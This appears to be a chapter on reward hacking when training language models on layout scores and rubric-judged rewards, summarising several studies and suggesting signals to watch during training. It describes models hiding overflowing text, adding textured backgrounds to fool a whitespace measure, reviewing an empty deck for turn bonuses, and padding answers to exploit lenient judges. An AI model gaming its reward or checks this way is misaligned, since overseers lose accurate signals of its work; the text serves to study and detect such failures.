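In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with computed layout scores as the reward, and people rated its slides higher afterwards. The model could already write slides in HTML. In training it got a brief, some research and the earlier slides of a deck, and made eight attempts at the next slide.

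A program measured four faults: a distorted aspect ratio, excessive whitespace, colliding elements and visual imbalance. It converted each measurement to a reward from 0 to 1, normalised the four rewards separately and added the results. A slide that didn't render got an overall reward of 0.

People with experience in slide design then scored slides from several versions of the model without knowing which was which:

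| Training reward | Slides within 5% of 16:9 | GPT-5-mini's score | People's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 36% | 4.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini's overall mark for the slide image | 45% | 4.75 | 3.35 |
| Layout measures, normalised as a sum | 75% | 4.73 | 3.44 |
| Layout measures, normalised separately | 85% | 4.77 | 3.56 |

About half of the rise from 3.31 to 3.56 came with separate normalisation. The second row shows the risk of using an LLM judge as the reward. GPT-5-mini scored the model trained on its own marks slightly higher than the model in the third row, but people preferred the third-row model. GPT-5-mini also gave all eight attempts the same mark on about 30% of prompts, so the model had nothing to learn from those prompts. With the separately normalised layout measures, all eight attempts got the same mark on 0.14% of prompts.

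The reward leaves out colour, the choice of images, the amount of information and whether the slide does what the user asked. It therefore misses unsuitable image content, which was the most common of the 21 kinds of fault that annotators labelled in about 2,000 slides. Its defect rate was 80.8%, compared with 56.0% for aspect ratio. Pan and colleagues chose layout because it was the strongest predictor of which of two slides the annotators preferred overall.

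The people who scored the trained models were also asked to focus on layout, so the experiment is good evidence that training on these measures improves layout as people see it. It doesn't show that the slides became more useful. For example, a model trained this way might add a well-balanced chart of the rent to the warehouse deck even if the chart doesn't help the reader.

These simple measures still had loopholes. The model learned to keep the aspect ratio right by hiding text that overflowed the slide instead of shortening it. It also added textured backgrounds, which the whitespace measure counted as content. The team fixed both problems by removing the hiding instructions and the backgrounds before measuring. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that a larger Zhipu model also cut off long content.

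The most serious problem appeared when the researchers removed the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. The total rose from 3.35 to 3.89 out of 4, but the model abandoned most of its designs and produced slides from a few conservative templates. None of the four components measures variety, so this version still received the highest total.

### Reviewing an empty deck

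Kumar and Arunachalam's slide model scored 0.724 after 200 training steps. They continued the run to 1,000 steps, and by step 300 the model had stopped producing usable decks.

The model works in turns, using a tool on each one to search the web, write a slide or review the deck. The reward for a turn is:

turn reward = change in the deck's total + bonus or penalty

A successful action adds 0.01 to the reward, finishing the deck adds 0.1, and a failed action subtracts 0.02. The review tool always returns success, even when there is nothing to review. At step 300, the model took two useful actions and then reviewed the deck for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it was reviewing an empty deck on all 35 turns, which earned 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 for a deck with a quality score of 0.

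The training curve showed no sign of a problem throughout. The average reward rose from −0.95 to about −0.1 on a harsher scale, which gave −1 for an action that failed and −2 for one that the program couldn't read.

Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the small group size. They compared only two attempts per prompt, so the better one always got the same advantage, however narrow its lead.

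The bonus is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because making a deck still earned a higher reward. A deck with a total of 0.72, finished in 22 turns, would earn roughly 0.72 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 1.03, about three times as much as 35 reviews. The harsh penalties for failure probably mattered more. Writing a slide sometimes fails and reviewing never does, so reviewing would often score higher when two attempts were compared.

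The problem wasn't the six-component total. It was 0 from step 300 onwards, so scoring a few finished decks at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) would have shown the collapse immediately.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Training can also raise the total without improving the work. The most detailed evidence concerns answers to medical and science questions, not documents. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes. The judge may pass criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit things that make an answer good.

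They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on rubric totals, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same criteria. Judge error is measured by the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel judges fail / weight of all newly passed criteria

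If the training judge now passes ten equally weighted criteria that it failed at the last check, and the panel unanimously fails four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

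By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but of the same kinds and in similar proportions. On the warehouse report, typical errors would be to pass "compares rent and staffing costs" when the report gives only the rent, to assume a recommendation the report never states, or to accept a figure for the wrong site.

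To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, their scores without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
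| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The balance of criteria in the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a fact or check that a fault is absent had 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. The answers also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline in medical answers.

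Comparing all the runs gives a rough idea of how much each cause matters. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline in both fields, and preventing much of the rest would require a better rubric.

When the panel judges without a rubric, its verdicts may differ from experts' opinions, as the LLM judge's rankings of whole decks did on PresentBench. But the warehouse report's rubric also mostly rewards including information, so a model trained on it could add facts until the board can't find the recommendation.

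### Components that fall while the total rises

One component can get worse during training while gains in others hide the loss. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* trained one of its slide models on five layout measures, normalised separately, and tested it on professional tasks unlike those in training. The total rose from 3.35 to 3.37 out of 5, but the aspect ratio score fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Training on the same tasks with a KL penalty raised both, to 3.62 and 0.75. After this stage, the main results cover only the five measures used as the reward and include no human scores.

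*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports the same pattern in chat answers. It sorts the criteria into five components: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total rose, the score for communication style stayed flat. After statistically removing the overlap between components, the paper finds that both style and factual reliability declined. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily because the model earned points elsewhere by adding redundant material.

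They attribute this to the hidden weight of components with many criteria, which lets the model raise its total score by sacrificing a component with few criteria. Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, scores each component, normalises the scores within the group of attempts, and averages them with equal weights. It includes only the components that the prompt's rubric covers, usually two to five.

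The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, when the damage usually appears:

| Test | Rubric total as reward | Components normalised separately | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.41 | 72.46 | 5.05 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.56 | 83.16 | 3.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.71 | 49.70 | 8.99 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.76 | 55.68 | 1.92 |

The gain was smallest in medicine, where the component weights were already the most even. By step 600, chat answers were 13% shorter than with the ordinary total. A developer watching only the rubric total would have seen no difference, because it rose equally fast under both methods.

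When Xia and colleagues averaged the component scores with equal weights but didn't normalise them, the chat result fell to 64.76, worse than with the ordinary total, because the components with the widest spread now dominated.

Balancing the components differently cannot add one that the rubric lacks. For chat, the researchers therefore tried a reward model trained to predict which answer people prefer overall. Used alone, it scored 77.08 on Arena-Hard, ahead of both component-based rewards. The best result, 79.58, came from removing the part of the preference score that the components already predicted and combining the rest with a component-based reward. Arena-Hard also measures overall preference, which gives a preference reward an advantage. Even so, the result is a reason for a company that has collected enough of its directors' overall judgements to include them in the reward.

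### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If a tidy summary at the top of each answer satisfies "well organised", the model soon writes one whether or not it helps. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their totals stay comparable.

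They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, scored answers to separate test questions. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best checkpoint | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
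| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, Claude's score for the medical answers peaked near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44. In science, answers from late in training consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

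Dropout improved scores late in training by up to 7 points in science and, with a smaller model, 3 in medicine. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most also did worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results further, because a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut.

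These gains are modest compared with what the model lost by training for too long. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell from 69.8 at its best to an average of 57.4. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints inflates the score a little, but not by ten points. A developer who can check the model occasionally with a second judge may gain more by knowing when to stop training than by changing the reward.

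### Signs to watch during training

Suppose the bicycle-parts company trains its own slide model on the 2:5:3 total. Every 100 steps, the model makes decks for the same 20 briefs, which aren't used in training. The training judge and an outside judge score them with the same rubric. The operations director sees each deck beside the original model's deck for that brief and picks one, without seeing any scores. The log might look like this:

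| Step | Total | Content | Rendering | Design | Words per slide | Outside judge's total | Director prefers the new deck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 45 | 6.0 | – |
| 100 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 50 | 6.7 | 14 of 20 |
| 200 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 58 | 6.9 | 15 of 20 |
| 300 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 95 | 6.3 | 7 of 20 |

The total is highest at step 300, but the company should use the model from step 200. By step 300, the content score has risen 1.2 points, the design score has fallen 1.0, and the slides have far more words. The gap between the two judges has grown from 0.3 points to 1.7, and the director again prefers the original decks.

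A constant gap between the judges may only mean that one is stricter, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's errors. Because the outside judge uses the same rubric, it can't show what the rubric leaves out, so the company also needs the director's choices. If the director came to dislike the decks while both judges' totals kept rising, the rubric would be the more likely problem.

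Length is the easiest sign to track. Training on the sum of separate criteria can roughly double it, as in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), but some growth is useful if the original answers left things out. In a deck with a fixed number of slides, the extra material would appear as more words per slide, and in a report as more pages.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that needs access to the model's internal probabilities but no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap should shrink as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In their medical and science runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The check hasn't been tested on slides, and because it relies on the rubric, it can't detect a component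 missing from the rubric.

Someone should also read a sample of the decks at each checkpoint. *OPD Before RL* describes answers that gained points by claiming to be correct, which a reader would notice at once. If the company changes the reward to close a loophole, it has to rescore the earlier checkpoints before comparing them with new ones, as *CogEvol* does. Because the company used the 20 briefs to help choose the checkpoint, it should confirm the choice on new briefs before the board sees a deck.
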